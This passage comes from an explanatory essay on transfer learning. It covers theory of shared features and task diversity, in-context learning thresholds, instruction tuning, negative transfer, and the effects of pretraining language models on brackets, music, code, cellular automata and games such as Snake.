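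If tasks come at random from a common source, as Baxter assumed, then in the worst case the error on a new task falls only as the number of training tasks grows, and extra examples of each task don't help. Du, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Few-Shot Learning via Learning the Representation, Provably*, removed this limit by assuming instead that the training tasks cover whatever the new task needs.

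In their simplest case, each input is a list of *d* numbers. A small number *k* of shared features, each a weighted sum of the inputs, contains everything relevant, and the answer to any task is a weighted sum of those features plus random noise. The learner first uses *T* training tasks, with *n* examples of each, to find the features. It then keeps the features fixed and uses *m* examples of the new task to learn only how to weight them. Leaving out constants, a logarithm and a factor for how well the training inputs cover the new ones, the bounds are:

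Error with shared features: *dk*/(*nT*) + *k*/*m*

Error when learning from scratch: *d*/*m*

Error here means squared error beyond what the best possible predictor would make, as a multiple of the variance of the noise. The first term is the cost of finding the features, and every example from every training task helps to reduce it. The second is the cost of learning the new task once the features are known. Take 1,000 inputs and 10 shared features:

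| Training | Cost of finding features | Cost of new task | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks × 10,000 examples, then 100 new examples | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 tasks × 10,000 examples, then 100 new examples | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.101 |
| 100 tasks × 10,000 examples, then 1,000 new examples | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| From scratch, 100 new examples | – | – | 10 |

The 10 means that learning from scratch fails, and it shouldn't be taken literally, because 100 examples cannot determine 1,000 unknown weights. Getting down to 0.11 without the shared features would take about 9,000 examples of the new task instead of 100.

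Multiplying the number of training tasks by ten barely changes the total error, since the remaining error comes from having so few examples of the new task. At least in this model, broad training makes practice on the target task more productive but cannot replace it. The broad training also uses a million examples, and a developer with a million examples of the new task could reach an error of about 0.001 from scratch. Relative transfer is therefore poor here whenever direct data is available. The case for training on other tasks depends on their data being much easier to get, which is what Ngo assumes about simulated worlds and company heads.

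The theorem applies only if each training task has many more examples than there are inputs. With 1,000 examples of each task, the formula would give 0.2 but the proof wouldn't apply. The number of new examples must also be well above the number of shared features, and there must be at least twice as many training tasks as features. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that a few features underlie all the tasks. It shows how much a learner gains if they do, but not whether Snake and algebra share any features.

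### When the training tasks miss something

Du and colleagues also require the training tasks, taken together, to use all the shared features to a similar extent. *On the Theory of Transfer Learning* (Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin, 2020) turned this requirement into a general measure of task diversity that applies to other kinds of model, including neural networks.

A learner sees only the answers to its training tasks, not the features themselves. Suppose 100 tasks use nine of the ten features and none uses the tenth. The learner could replace the tenth feature with nonsense and still get every training answer right. If the new task depends on the tenth feature, training will not help with that part of it, no matter how many examples of the same 100 tasks the learner sees.

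Learning also suffers when the training tasks use a feature only weakly. In the linear case, Tripuraneni and colleagues measure diversity by how strongly the tasks use the feature direction they use least, and the part of their error bound that comes from learning the features is divided by this number. If there are two features, and half the tasks depend only on the first and half only on the second, the measure is 0.5. If instead every task gives the first feature a weight of 1, and the second a weight of 0.1 in half the tasks and −0.1 in the other half, the measure falls to 0.01 and that part of the bound becomes fifty times larger. Adding thousands of similar tasks does not raise the measure.

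The diversity of training tasks is distinct from their number. A learner trained on a thousand board games in which both players can see everything may get little practice at reasoning about hidden information, and adding one card game might teach it more than adding another thousand such board games. A developer who wants general capability therefore has to ask what the training tasks leave out, which is difficult when nobody can list what a job like running a company requires.

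A learner may happen to find the right feature even when the guarantee is weak, but a developer who counts on this is relying on luck.

### From memorised tasks to unseen ones

In the theory above, the learner adjusts its weights to fit the new task. Large language models can often learn a task from a few examples in their input, without adjusting their weights. This ability, called in-context learning, is close to the fast learning on the job that Ngo hoped broad training would produce, so it matters how much training variety it requires.

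Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, studied a version simple enough for the ideal behaviour to be known exactly. Each task was a secret list of eight weights. Each example had eight random numbers and a result, calculated as their weighted sum plus some noise. A small transformer (the type of network behind language models) saw up to 16 such examples in a row and had to predict each result. Every training sequence used one task from a fixed pool, drawn before training, with fresh numbers.

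A model can do well at this in two ways. It can memorise the pool, work out which stored tasks best match the examples, and answer accordingly. Or it can estimate the weights directly from the examples using ridge regression, a standard statistical method. Memorising is the best strategy for tasks in the pool, so training rewards it, but ridge regression is the best strategy for new tasks.

Transformers trained on a pool of up to about 64 tasks behaved like memorisers and did badly on new tasks. As the pool grew, they moved gradually towards ridge regression, with the clearest change somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Training on more sequences from the same pool made a model rely more on memory below that threshold but brought it closer to ridge regression above it, even though memorising would have given a lower training error. Above the threshold, the transformer solved new tasks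 about as well as any method could.

More data can therefore hurt when the variety is too low. Capacity also matters, unlike in Caruana's experiments. A smaller transformer, with half the layers, reached the threshold at only 2,048 to 4,096 tasks, and making it deeper or wider raised the threshold. This is probably because a larger network can store more tasks before it needs a general method. Raventós and colleagues found that the threshold rose only about fourfold, from roughly 16,000 tasks to 65,000, when each task had 32 weights instead of 8. The space of possible tasks grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the models' success cannot have depended on training tasks that densely covered the space.

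Researchers disagree about whether a model above the threshold would keep its general method if training went on for long enough. Raventós and colleagues quadrupled the training of their smaller model and found the threshold unchanged. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) dispute their conclusion in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*. In their regression experiments, models trained on 256 or 512 tasks kept getting closer to ridge regression, but they approached the memorising strategy faster. Wurgaft and colleagues think such models would probably start to lose their general method eventually, though this could take a very long time. They explain the pattern as a trade-off. Memorising fits the training data better but becomes more complicated with every task in the pool, while the complexity of the general method stays the same. Early in training, the model uses the simpler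 method, and more task variety extends that period.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, offer a possible way to reconcile the two results. Their tasks were Markov chains, random sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it, and they found evidence of two thresholds:

- Below the first, the model memorises the chains without ever reaching the best general method.
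- Between the two, it learns the general method first and later abandons it for memory.
- Above the second, it appears to keep the general method indefinitely.

The first threshold depends on which of the two mechanisms forms faster. The second seems to depend on capacity, because past that point the model can no longer reliably store and retrieve individual chains. Gibson and colleagues inferred the second threshold indirectly, from how the time before memorisation grows as chains are added. If regression works the same way, the models that Wurgaft and colleagues tested may have been between the two thresholds.

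The number of training tasks may also be the wrong measure of whether a learner will generalise. Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, argue that the general method is an incomplete form of memorising. They studied kernel regression, an older technique that compares new cases with training cases using a fixed measure of similarity. It first learned the average of the training tasks, and then something close to the general method, which depends mostly on how the tasks spread out around that average. Their theory predicts that with enough data it would then learn the details that identify individual tasks, and generalise worse. This happened with a pool of only 16 tasks.

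Turnbull and Simon then removed the finer details from the pools of tasks given to transformers while keeping the number of tasks the same. This substantially delayed memorisation. They conclude that what matters is how closely the tasks follow a smooth, bell-shaped distribution, not how many there are.

Turnbull and Simon's result also complicates the explanation based on shared features, because kernel regression learned to solve unseen tasks even though it cannot build new features. They acknowledge that feature learning makes the process more efficient. But generalising to new tasks isn't evidence that a model has found a deep structure that the tasks share. The model may not have trained for long enough to memorise the training tasks.

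All these experiments test on new tasks from the same distribution as the training pool. Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, tested on tasks from regions that training had left out. Each task was a set of weights, represented as a point on a sphere. They trained transformers on points within some angle of the north pole and tested them on the whole sphere. When the training region extended less than about 120 degrees from the pole, the models did well inside it and worse outside. When it extended further, they did about equally well everywhere, including near the south pole, where the correct weights are almost the opposite of those at the north pole.

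This result is less dramatic than it sounds, because the models had only a fairly small gap to fill. A region reaching 120 degrees from the pole covers three quarters of the surface of an ordinary three-dimensional sphere, and about 94% in the ten dimensions of the main experiment. Even so, Goddard and colleagues show that the variety and number of training tasks have separate effects. Across 480 models, those trained on few tasks did poorly everywhere, those trained on many tasks from a narrow region did well only in that region, and only those trained on many tasks from a wide region did well everywhere. Within their own region, the narrowly trained models needed fewer examples than a general-purpose method, so they may be the better choice for a job that never changes.

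*Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that the transition persists when the training tasks have an uneven structure and does not depend on which tasks appear in the test.

In most of these experiments, an unseen task is the same kind of problem with different numbers. Every regression task requires a weighted sum, so this is near transfer by the definitions used for people. Goddard and colleagues cite other studies in which transformers largely failed when the type of relation between inputs and answers changed. The threshold of about 32,000 tasks also can't be applied directly to language models, because nobody knows how to count the tasks in a collection of web text.

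### Training on many language tasks

Instruction tuning takes a model that has already learned to predict text and trains it on dozens of tasks written as instructions. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Jason Wei and colleagues at Google used this method to build FLAN from a model with 137 billion parameters and more than 60 datasets. They grouped the datasets by type, such as translation or question answering, and tested FLAN on each type only after leaving all datasets of that type out of training. With no examples in the prompt, FLAN beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets, and its results on held-out types improved as the researchers added more types to the training.

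The same training made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at held-out tasks. Wei and colleagues suggested that the training tasks had used up the smaller models' capacity. That can't be a general rule about size. In the same year, Victor Sanh and colleagues built T0, which had only 11 billion parameters and a different kind of pretraining, and it often outperformed models up to 16 times its size on tasks it had not trained on.

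ExT5, by Vamsi Aribandi and colleagues, mixed 107 language tasks into pretraining. The team tried to work out which tasks belonged together, but found that adding more tasks was more reliable than choosing a set by hand. This agrees with the theory, since a developer who can't tell which features are missing is more likely to include them by training on many tasks.

Later work found diminishing returns. In *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (2022), Hyung Won Chung and colleagues trained on up to 1,836 tasks, but most of the improvement came by 282. They offered two explanations. The later tasks may have added little that was new, as one would expect from Tripuraneni and colleagues' measure. Or the training may mostly have taught the model to express knowledge it already had from pretraining, in which case a few hundred tasks would be plenty.

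Instruction tuning shows that varied training can help with types of task missing from that training. It is weaker evidence about non-target tasks, because people want many of the training tasks done for their own sake. All the tests also require a skill practiced in training, reading an instruction and answering in the expected form, so some of the gain on unfamiliar types of task must come from that skill.

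### When tasks get in one another's way

Adding tasks can also make a learner worse. Caruana had a robot predict what its sensors would detect 1, 2, 4 and 8 metres ahead. Learning all four distances together reduced the error at 8 metres by 11% but raised it by 3% at 1 metre. The increase could be due to chance, but Caruana suspected that joint training tends to help hard tasks and sometimes harms easy ones, which have less room to improve. That harm doesn't matter to a developer who only cares about the hard task.

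Summing the training signals from several tasks strengthens the features they share, but it can also make the tasks interfere with each other. Suppose a network has two parameters. Task A would improve if training changed them by (1, 0), and task B would improve if training changed them by (−2, 1). The sum is (−1, 1), which moves the first parameter in the wrong direction for task A, so task A gets worse. Researchers say that two gradients conflict when multiplying their matching entries and adding the results gives a negative number. Here the result is 1 × −2 + 0 × 1 = −2.

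In *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), Tianhe Yu and colleagues proposed removing from each task's change the part that directly opposes the other's before adding the changes together. In this example, A's change becomes (0.2, 0.4) and B's becomes (0, 1). Their sum is (0.2, 1.4), which improves both tasks. Several similar methods followed, but Vitaly Kurin and colleagues found in 2022 that adding the tasks' errors together, with ordinary precautions against overfitting, worked about as well as these methods. Conflict at a single step may not matter much if the network can later find parameters that suit both tasks.

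In *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?* (2020), Trevor Standley and colleagues trained networks on different combinations of five vision tasks, including estimating depth and finding edges, and compared them with separate networks under the same computing budget. Some combinations did better than separate networks and others did worse, depending on the size of the network and the amount of data. The team could not predict which combinations would help from how well a network trained on one task could later be adapted to another. A developer therefore can't assume that a non-target task will affect a large model the same way it affects a small one.

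Negative transfer also depends on the training method. In the Snake experiment, training on the game improved mathematics performance when the model learned from rewards but reduced it when the model learned by imitation.

Larger models reduce the problem but do not remove it. In *ATLAS*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments on models with up to 8 billion parameters to measure how much training on one language helps or harms another. If each language counts as a task, this is one of the largest studies of its kind. They estimated that a developer who doubles the number of languages can maintain performance with a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much total data. Doubling the languages would require twice the data if training on one did not help with the others, so each language needs 17% less of its own data, though the model must be larger to fit them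 all.

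## What pretraining on text, code and formal languages transfers

Next-word prediction is by far the largest case of non-target training, and the resulting models can translate, summarise and do arithmetic. Ngo used GPT-3 as support for premise 4, but web text also contains translations, summaries and worked sums. A cleaner test is to train a network on material that cannot contain the target, such as piano music or strings of brackets, and see whether it then gets better at language.

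### What GPT-2 and GPT-3 showed

Before 2019, developers usually trained or adapted a separate model for each language task. Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, only to predict the text of about 8 million web pages. With no further training, it set records on seven of eight standard tests of text prediction, which are very close to what it was trained on. It was much weaker on tasks less like its training. It produced summaries of news articles without having been trained to, but they were barely better than three sentences picked at random from the article.

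GPT-3, released in 2020, was over a hundred times larger than GPT-2. Tom Brown and colleagues found that it could often pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Given such examples, it solved all of their two-digit addition problems and 80% of the three-digit ones.

### How much of the target is already in web text

Radford's team removed most non-English pages from GPT-2's training text, but about 10 megabytes of French remained, and GPT-2 could translate a little. The team also found English sentences in the text with French translations beside them. In 2023, Eleftheria Briakou, Colin Cherry and George Foster searched the training text of PaLM, a later Google model, and found over 30 million translation pairs in at least 44 languages. Their experiments on smaller models showed that this material substantially improved translation, though the effect shrank as models grew.

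Memorisation explains less of GPT-3's success at arithmetic. Brown's team searched the training text for 2,000 of their three-digit additions and found only 17. GPT-3 must therefore have produced most of its correct answers by generalising from other sums, which is only near transfer.

Next-word prediction is a non-target task, but it includes a lot of practice at target tasks. For example, predicting the word after "the French for cheese is" requires translation. GPT-3 is therefore good evidence that training on one task with easily collected data can replace training on many tasks whose data is hard to collect, but it is much weaker evidence that skills carry over from tasks unlike the target.

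### From music and matched pairs to Spanish

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, on material such as piano music, Java code without its comments, and artificial symbols. They then froze the part of the network that relates symbols to one another and trained only its word embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) on Spanish, so the network could learn Spanish vocabulary but nothing new about how words connect.

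They measured the results by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

| First training material | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
| Random words at Spanish frequencies | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs of symbols | 171 |
| Pairs of symbols that may cross | 170 |
| Java code | 139 |
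| Turkish (the least helpful of 12 human languages) | 118 |
| English | 85 |
| Spanish | 52 |

The crossing pairs are almost the same as the random words at Spanish frequencies, except that each symbol appears again some distance later. This change cut perplexity by about two thirds. Nesting the pairs, as clauses nest in a sentence, did not reduce it further.

*Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026), a later study of music as a first stage of training, suggests that music might help because it resembles language in two ways. Notes form phrases and sections much as words form clauses and paragraphs, and a musical theme returns after a long gap much as a verb agrees with a distant subject. The results for paired symbols suggest that the long gaps may matter more than the hierarchy of phrases and sections.

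### What brackets have to do with sentences

Most later experiments let the whole network keep learning. They add a short stage of training on artificial data, called pre-pretraining, before ordinary pretraining. In *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) used bracket languages, whose rules are simple enough that researchers can tell what a model has to learn.

In a nested-bracket language, every opening bracket needs a matching closing one, and pairs can't cross. Suppose a string begins:

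( [ { }

The next symbol can be any opening bracket, but the only closing bracket allowed is ], because the square bracket opened after the round one and must close first. To predict this, a model needs the equivalent of an ordered list of open brackets. The curly pair is already closed, so the list contains only ( and [.

Hu and colleagues used 64 kinds of bracket and made opening and closing equally likely. A model that used only symbol frequencies would give each closing bracket a probability of 1/128, or about 0.8%, while one that tracks the open brackets can give the correct closing bracket 50%. Training therefore strongly favours changes to the network that improve this tracking.

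The same ability helps with this sentence:

The keys that the guard whom the prisoners distrust carries are rusty.

In a sentence that begins "The keys that the guard that the prisoners distrust carries are", the verbs come in the reverse order of their subjects. "Distrust" goes with "prisoners", "carries" with "guard", and "are" with "keys". The nearest noun before "carries" is "prisoners", which would need "carry". A network that can already track open brackets might only have to learn that nouns act like opening brackets and verbs like closing ones.

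This explanation is too simple, because the most useful language in the study allowed pairs to cross, as in ( [ { ] ) }. A model of that language has to track how many brackets of each kind are open, but not their order. Hu and colleagues argue that the best languages combine long-range structure like that of human language with rules that transformers can learn well enough to apply to longer strings. Strict nesting with many kinds of bracket fails the second condition by their theoretical criterion.

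Researchers trained a model with 1 billion parameters on about 1.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Training it briefly on strings of brackets first let it reach the same loss, a measure of prediction error, with 33% fewer tokens in total. Each bracket token replaced about 17 tokens of text. In experiments on a smaller model, random strings made the model worse, and strings that repeated themselves didn't help. Strings with the same short-range statistics as the bracket strings, but without the bracket rule, also did worse than the bracket strings. Too much bracket training reduced the benefit.

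To look for the mechanism, Hu and colleagues identified the half of the model's attention heads (the parts that bring in information from earlier in the text) that mattered most for brackets. After the model had learned English, they switched off the other half. The model predicted text and judged grammar better than when they switched off heads at random, so it was reusing what it had built for brackets. The bracket stage raised the model's overall grammar score but lowered its score on some kinds of grammar question.

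### Copying from nonsense

In *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?*, Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) trained a small network on 100,000 documents made of random three-letter "words", using tasks like copying every sentence that contains a keyword. They then fine-tuned the network to write real summaries and scored its summaries by how many words they shared with ones written by people.

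On news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, the network pretrained on nonsense scored 35.2, compared with 39.4 for one pretrained on real text and 9.9 for one fine-tuned in the same way without pretraining. Averaged over this test and one on basketball reports, pretraining on nonsense gave 95% of the benefit of ordinary pretraining. On two tests with much shorter summaries, it gave only 37%.

Much of what transferred was copying. In one pretraining task, the network had to reproduce a document and fill in a missing stretch. When Krishna and colleagues asked for only the missing stretch, which removed the copying, the news score fell from 34.5 to 10.2. An older network with a built-in copying mechanism scored 29.7 without pretraining, and pretraining it on nonsense text didn't improve its score.

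A news summary can reuse whole phrases from the article, so a network that copies well can already do most of the task. A summary that is only one short sentence long probably requires more rewriting, which depends on knowing what words mean, and nonsense text cannot teach that. Copying also doesn't help with every task. Hu and colleagues found that practice at repeating strings did not improve text prediction.

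### From text to images and proteins

Skills learned from text can also help with other kinds of data. Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021), in *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, froze all but about 0.1% of GPT-2's parameters and trained the rest on tasks such as classifying images and predicting how proteins fold. They compared this model with one of the same architecture whose frozen parameters were random.

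GPT-2 classified 68.2% of small photographs correctly, against 61.7% for the random network. It scored 12.7% against 9.3% on proteins, and 100% against 75.8% at recalling strings of ones and zeros. Text pretraining therefore helped, but the random network, whose frozen parameters were untrained, came within 6.5 percentage points of GPT-2 on photographs.

A network pretrained on images scored 72.5% on photographs, better than GPT-2, but only 7.5% on proteins, worse than the random network. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins may be more like language, since both are sequences of distinct units with something like a grammar. If so, transfer depends on how well the pretraining data match the target data.

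### Cellular automata

A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells that all change by the same rule. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest kind, in which each cell is 0 or 1 and its next state depends only on its current state and those of its two neighbours. These three cells can form eight patterns, and a rule assigns 0 or 1 to each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Some produce a blank row, some a repeating pattern and some apparent chaos.

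Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, trained separate models to predict the behaviour of different rules, then tested them on reasoning puzzles and chess moves. Models trained on rules with complex behaviour did better than those trained on uniform or repetitive rules, and often better than those trained on chaotic ones. The team conjectured that creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity.

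*Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) found that the best level of complexity for the automata depends on the target. Automata that were harder to compress helped most with web text, while more regular ones helped most with code, which is more regular than web text.

In their experiments, each sequence of grids followed a different rule, supplied by a small random neural network, so a model had to infer the rule from the preceding grids. Raventós and colleagues found the same effect in regression, where models relied less on memorising when they were trained on a large enough pool of tasks.

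After 164 million tokens of this, models with up to 3 billion parameters reached 4–6% lower perplexity on text, maths and code than models without it, and learned 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast. On school maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, the score rose only from 36.6% to 37.9%, but on a varied set of reasoning tasks, with four attempts at each, it rose from 25.9% to 36.5%. Programming did not reliably improve.

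### Is artificial data better than more text?

Lee and colleagues found that training first on 164 million tokens of automata data worked better than training first on 1.6 billion tokens of web text. Hu and colleagues found that training on brackets helped more than training on the same amount of extra text. In both cases relative transfer is above 1, meaning that training on the non-target task helped more than direct practice.

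Veitsman, Mayer Martins and colleagues (2026), in *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning*, found the opposite. They trained small models on music, artificial grammars, automata or proteins, then on a collection of English, Dutch and Chinese text about the size of a child's language exposure. The best of these materials let a model match the baseline's loss with about 60% of the tokens, but extra English text worked far better than any of them. None of the artificial materials reliably improved average scores on language tests, and the differences were around one percentage point.

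The amount of text may explain the disagreement. A model that will be trained on 9 billion tokens gains little from a few more, so almost any useful alternative will look good by comparison. Extra text helps more when text is scarce. The figures above 1 may therefore mostly reflect how little extra text helped models that already had plenty.

### Which parts of the network carry the benefit

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) pretrained networks on many simple procedures, including sorting, removing duplicates and matching brackets. Pretraining small networks on brackets raised their accuracy at finding one item in a long list from about 10% to 98%. The benefit disappeared when the team shuffled the symbols in their best training sequences. It also mostly disappeared when they shuffled the trained parameters within each layer, which keeps the parameters' sizes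 but destroys their arrangement. So the pretraining did more than set the parameters to a convenient size.

Pretraining also taught the networks things that hurt their later performance. Networks pretrained to remove duplicates scored 19% on the list task with all their pretrained weights, but 89% with only their pretrained attention layers and the rest reinitialized.

Researchers disagree about which parts of a pretrained model to keep for learning ordinary language. Lee and colleagues found that keeping the attention layers helped most, and that also keeping the MLPs, the other main layers, made web text harder to learn. Jiang and colleagues found that the MLPs helped most with natural language and the attention layers with pure code. The two teams used different artificial data, which may explain the disagreement, but there is not yet a general rule for which parts to keep.

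Facts and word meanings do not carry over in any of these experiments, so a model still has to learn them from text. Sequences of brackets contain no facts, and most of the teams discarded the embeddings learned from the artificial data because a symbol in an automaton has no counterpart in English.

### Code in pretraining

Code falls between bracket sequences and prose because it has strict structure but also contains English comments and meaningful names. Many developers want coding ability for its own sake, but the question here is whether training on code also helps with other tasks.

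Early evidence came from comparing finished models. Yao Fu and Tushar Khot speculated in 2022 that training on code was partly responsible for improved reasoning between versions of GPT-3.5, but those versions may have differed in other ways too. *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023) reports that a 2.6-billion-parameter model trained partly on code beat a 13-billion-parameter text-only model on a set of reasoning tasks, but the comparison included only three models.

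Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, controlled the amount of data in two ways. In one set of models, code replaced some of the text, so the total amount of data stayed the same. In the other, they added code to the full text. More code improved arithmetic and tasks with structured answers, such as turning a sentence into a logical formula, but it could harm performance on tasks that depend on grammar, word forms or knowledge of the world.

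Viraat Aryabumi and colleagues reported more positive results in the same year. Compared with training on text alone, their best mixtures of text and code produced relative gains of up to 8.2% on natural-language reasoning and 4.2% on world knowledge. The two studies disagree about knowledge, perhaps because they replaced different amounts of text with code. Replacing encyclopaedia articles with code leaves the model fewer facts to learn from.

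It is also unclear which feature of code helps. *On Code-Induced Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) tests this by damaging code in controlled ways, such as removing spacing or shuffling comments, and then fine-tuning models on the altered code. Damaging structure did more harm than damaging meaning, and pseudocode, an informal outline of a program, could work as well as real code. This fits the results for brackets, although fine-tuning a model already trained on a lot of code is a different test from pretraining.

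### Abstraction or faster learning

Hu and colleagues' model uses the same attention heads for brackets and English, which is abstraction in a narrow sense. But most of these studies measure how quickly a model learns from text afterwards, and a model that learns faster may not end up more capable.

Hu and colleagues' bracket stage saved about 0.5 billion tokens. In a training run of 10 trillion tokens, a fixed saving of that size would be 0.005% of the total, too little for any developer to notice, whereas a proportional saving would be a third of the total. Lee and colleagues found that the speed-up grew over a run of 98 billion tokens, which favours a proportional saving, but none of these experiments comes close to 10 trillion tokens.

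Artificial data may also help models learn faster from corrupted text. Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, found that 65 million artificial tokens let a model with 1 billion parameters reach the same loss with up to 49% less of this text.

In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) looked for lasting effects of training on artificial data before text. They trained small models on formal logical proofs, then on about 100 billion tokens of text. Final perplexity was only 1% better than that of an ordinary model trained without the proofs. On 17 simple tasks, such as changing word forms and answering questions about a passage, the models trained on proofs averaged 87.4%, against 77.3% for the ordinary model. This gap probably overstates the benefit, because Cheng and colleagues kept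 only tasks on which at least one model with an artificial first stage had reached 80%, which excludes any task where only the ordinary model did well. Models trained first on sorting and similar procedures ended slightly below the ordinary model.

Shinnick, Saratchandran and colleagues (2026), in *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity*, found a more specific effect from first training models to track a stack, a list in which the last item added is the first removed. If the instructions are to add A, add B, remove one and add C, the correct answer is C, A. After ordinary pretraining and fine-tuning, the smaller of two models scored up to 3.9 points higher on questions that require several steps, even though it was no better at predicting text. The gains came from questions in which each step depends on the previous one, such as finding a film's director and then the director's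 birthplace. There was no consistent gain on questions that compare two separate facts.

A queue removes items in the order they were added, so the same instructions would give the answer B, C. Models trained on queues did worse on these questions than models with no artificial stage. Stack practice helped most when it came before the text and gave no benefit when it came after. If the model had learned a portable skill, late practice would probably have helped at least a little. Shinnick and colleagues think early practice changes how the network learns from the text that follows.

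In *Learning to Learn a Language*, Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026) trained a 300-million-parameter model to predict sequences from small random programs, with a new program for every sequence. They then fixed its parameters and gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages. At first it needed 8 bits to encode each byte, the same as guessing at random. After reading a million bytes, it needed only 0.9 to 2.4 bits, depending on the language. Faster training cannot explain these results, because the model never trained on text. The model also predicted computer code, piano music and speech better than standard compression programs did.

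This is the closest of these experiments to what Ngo hoped for, since the model adapts to something new without further training. But it needs about 200,000 words of English to adapt, and even then it predicts Wikipedia less well than ordinary language models. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich also chose the settings of their random programs partly by checking which settings transferred best to human language, so the target had some influence on the training.

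## Training language models on games and puzzles

In the experiments with brackets and cellular automata, the artificial task came before the text. Other researchers have reversed the order by training a language model on games after it has learned from web text. Such a model has already learned what a probability is and how to measure a distance on a grid. Training on games would only have to make its use of this knowledge more reliable, which should be easier than teaching it from scratch.

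### One training step

*GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026) presents more than 360 game tasks, including mazes, dungeon crawls and arcade games, as text. The model receives a grid of symbols with a legend, writes out some reasoning and names a move. A program then applies the rules and returns the new grid. In the games used for training, the model's total score at the end of a game lies between −1 and 1.

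The training procedure then compares several attempts at the same game. Suppose the model plays Snake four times and scores 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The average is 0.3, so the first attempt is 0.6 above average and the others are each 0.2 below. Training makes everything the model wrote in the first attempt slightly more probable and everything it wrote in the others slightly less probable. In the main experiment, each update used 32 groups of 32 attempts.

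The reward therefore affects the reasoning as well as the moves. Training doesn't identify which sentence led to a good score, but over thousands of games, helpful sentences will appear more often in good attempts than in bad ones. Training on Snake could improve a model's mathematics in this way, because it might strengthen a habit that isn't specific to the game, such as checking each option in turn. But if all the attempts at a game get the same score, as when the model always wins or always loses, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from them.

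Xie and colleagues used a simpler version in their Snake experiment. They showed the model one position at a time and gave it a point for correctly naming the best and worst next moves, plus a tenth of a point for using the right format.

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by self-play, in which the model plays both sides of a game, so its opponent improves as it does. The player who moves first at tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so comparing every result with a single average would reward the model for moving first. They instead compared each result with the average for that game and side. Without this correction, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning, and its maths accuracy fell from 35% to 12%.

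### Snake, Rotation and the advice in the prompt

Xie and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba that accepts images. Besides Snake, they used a puzzle called Rotation, in which the model sees two pictures of an object and must decide whether it has turned by 90 or 180 degrees. They made 36,000 examples of each.

| Test (average score, %) | Before training | Snake | Rotation | Both |
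|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrated maths | 47.7 | 49.4 | 49.3 | 50.6 |
| Geometry | 44.8 | 55.0 | 57.9 | 57.1 |
| Arithmetic about scenes of 3D blocks | 54.9 | 82.6 | 80.7 | 81.7 |
| University subjects | 45.7 | 46.2 | 45.9 | 47.7 |
| General vision | 72.4 | – | – | 72.2 |

The largest gain, on scenes of blocks, probably has little to do with games in particular. Three of six rival models, which other teams had trained from the same base on maths and other reasoning problems, scored between 79% and 83% on the same test. The game-trained model's 28.7-point lead over a maths-trained rival on geometry is also less impressive than it looks, because it comes mostly from one of the two sets of questions, on which the rival scored only 3.8%. The untrained model scored 45.6% on that set, so the rival may have answered in the wrong format. The rival was slightly ahead on the other set.

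The model's average performance on general vision tasks barely changed, but it got worse at some of them. Its score for answering questions about documents fell from 95.7% to 92.7%, and its score on questions about real-world photographs also fell. Most of the competing models declined more.

Xie and colleagues also gave the model mathematical advice in the training prompts for Snake, written by another model, GPT-4o. For example, it was told to find the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (the number of squares across plus the number up or down). When they trained the model without this advice, its maths score rose from 47.7% to only 48.0%, instead of 49.4%. So most of Snake's small benefit to maths depended on telling the model to treat the game as a maths problem. More of the gains on geometry and blocks remained without the advice, at about 5 and 25 points respectively.

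Training on Snake and Rotation also helped with other video games. The model's total score on seven Atari games rose from 1,253 to 2,251, but 700 of those extra points came from Ms. Pac-Man, where scores run much higher than in most of the other games. Its Breakout score fell from 9 to 0.

### Playing against a copy of itself

Liu and colleagues trained language models on three text games chosen to exercise different skills. Tic-tac-toe requires spatial reasoning. Kuhn poker, a form of poker with a three-card deck, requires reasoning about probability. In the third game, players trade goods that they value differently. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, which has 4 billion parameters and had no instruction tuning. After 400 updates, its average score on eight tests (six of maths, one of graduate-level science and one of many academic subjects) rose from 34.0% to 44.5%.

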